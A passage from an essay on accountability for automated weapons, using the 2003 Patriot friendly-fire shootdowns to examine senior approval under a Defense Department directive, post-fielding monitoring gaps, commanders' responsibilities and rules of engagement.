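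The Patriot accidents fit her theory only partly. After the Tornado was destroyed, Central Command found no negligence and no one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, however, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it found that he could have stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair, arguing that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

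Senior approval could protect operators like that officer, because it would show that people far above them had accepted the weapon's controls and training. But it could also help a service blame them after an accident. The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to use appropriate judgment, and the senior officials verify before fielding that the controls are easy to understand. A service could cite those findings to argue that the weapon was sound, so the operator must have been at fault.

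### Who watches the weapon after approval?

Defenders of the review can fairly reply that it was meant to work alongside other controls. The service that owns a weapon must keep monitoring it, and the Department of Defense's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for collecting data once it is in use. If these duties are carried out well, somebody should notice when the munition's error rate rises from 0.5 to 1.4 percent.

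But the directive does not require anyone to send that finding to the three officials who approved the munition, and an approval has no expiry date. A bad result might lead only to more tests. The Patriot's later history shows the risk. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had improved the system's hardware, software and tactics, but in the later software test Hawley saw the same kinds of mistakes that had led to the 2003 accidents, including simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. Monitoring had found the problem, but the people asking to release the software played it down. A rule would close this gap if it sent such results straight to the approving officials and required them to decide whether the approval still stood.

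Commanders are responsible for each use. Writing for CNAS, Work proposes that anyone who authorizes an attack should know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. He also proposes that commanders act on any evidence that a weapon is not working as expected. This leaves the decision to the person who knows whether the search area is a desert or a busy coast. It works only if commanders receive accurate figures on how the weapon performs in both places, and those figures have to come from the same tests that the senior officials relied on.

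Work's proposal would also require an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants, covering design and testing as well as operator error. That breadth would help keep blame from falling automatically on the operators. Read literally, though, the proposal would not cover accidents like those of 2003, because the dead were military aircrew.

Rules of engagement can change within hours, which makes them the quickest way to limit a weapon that has gone wrong. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles at the areas the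 Patriots were defending.
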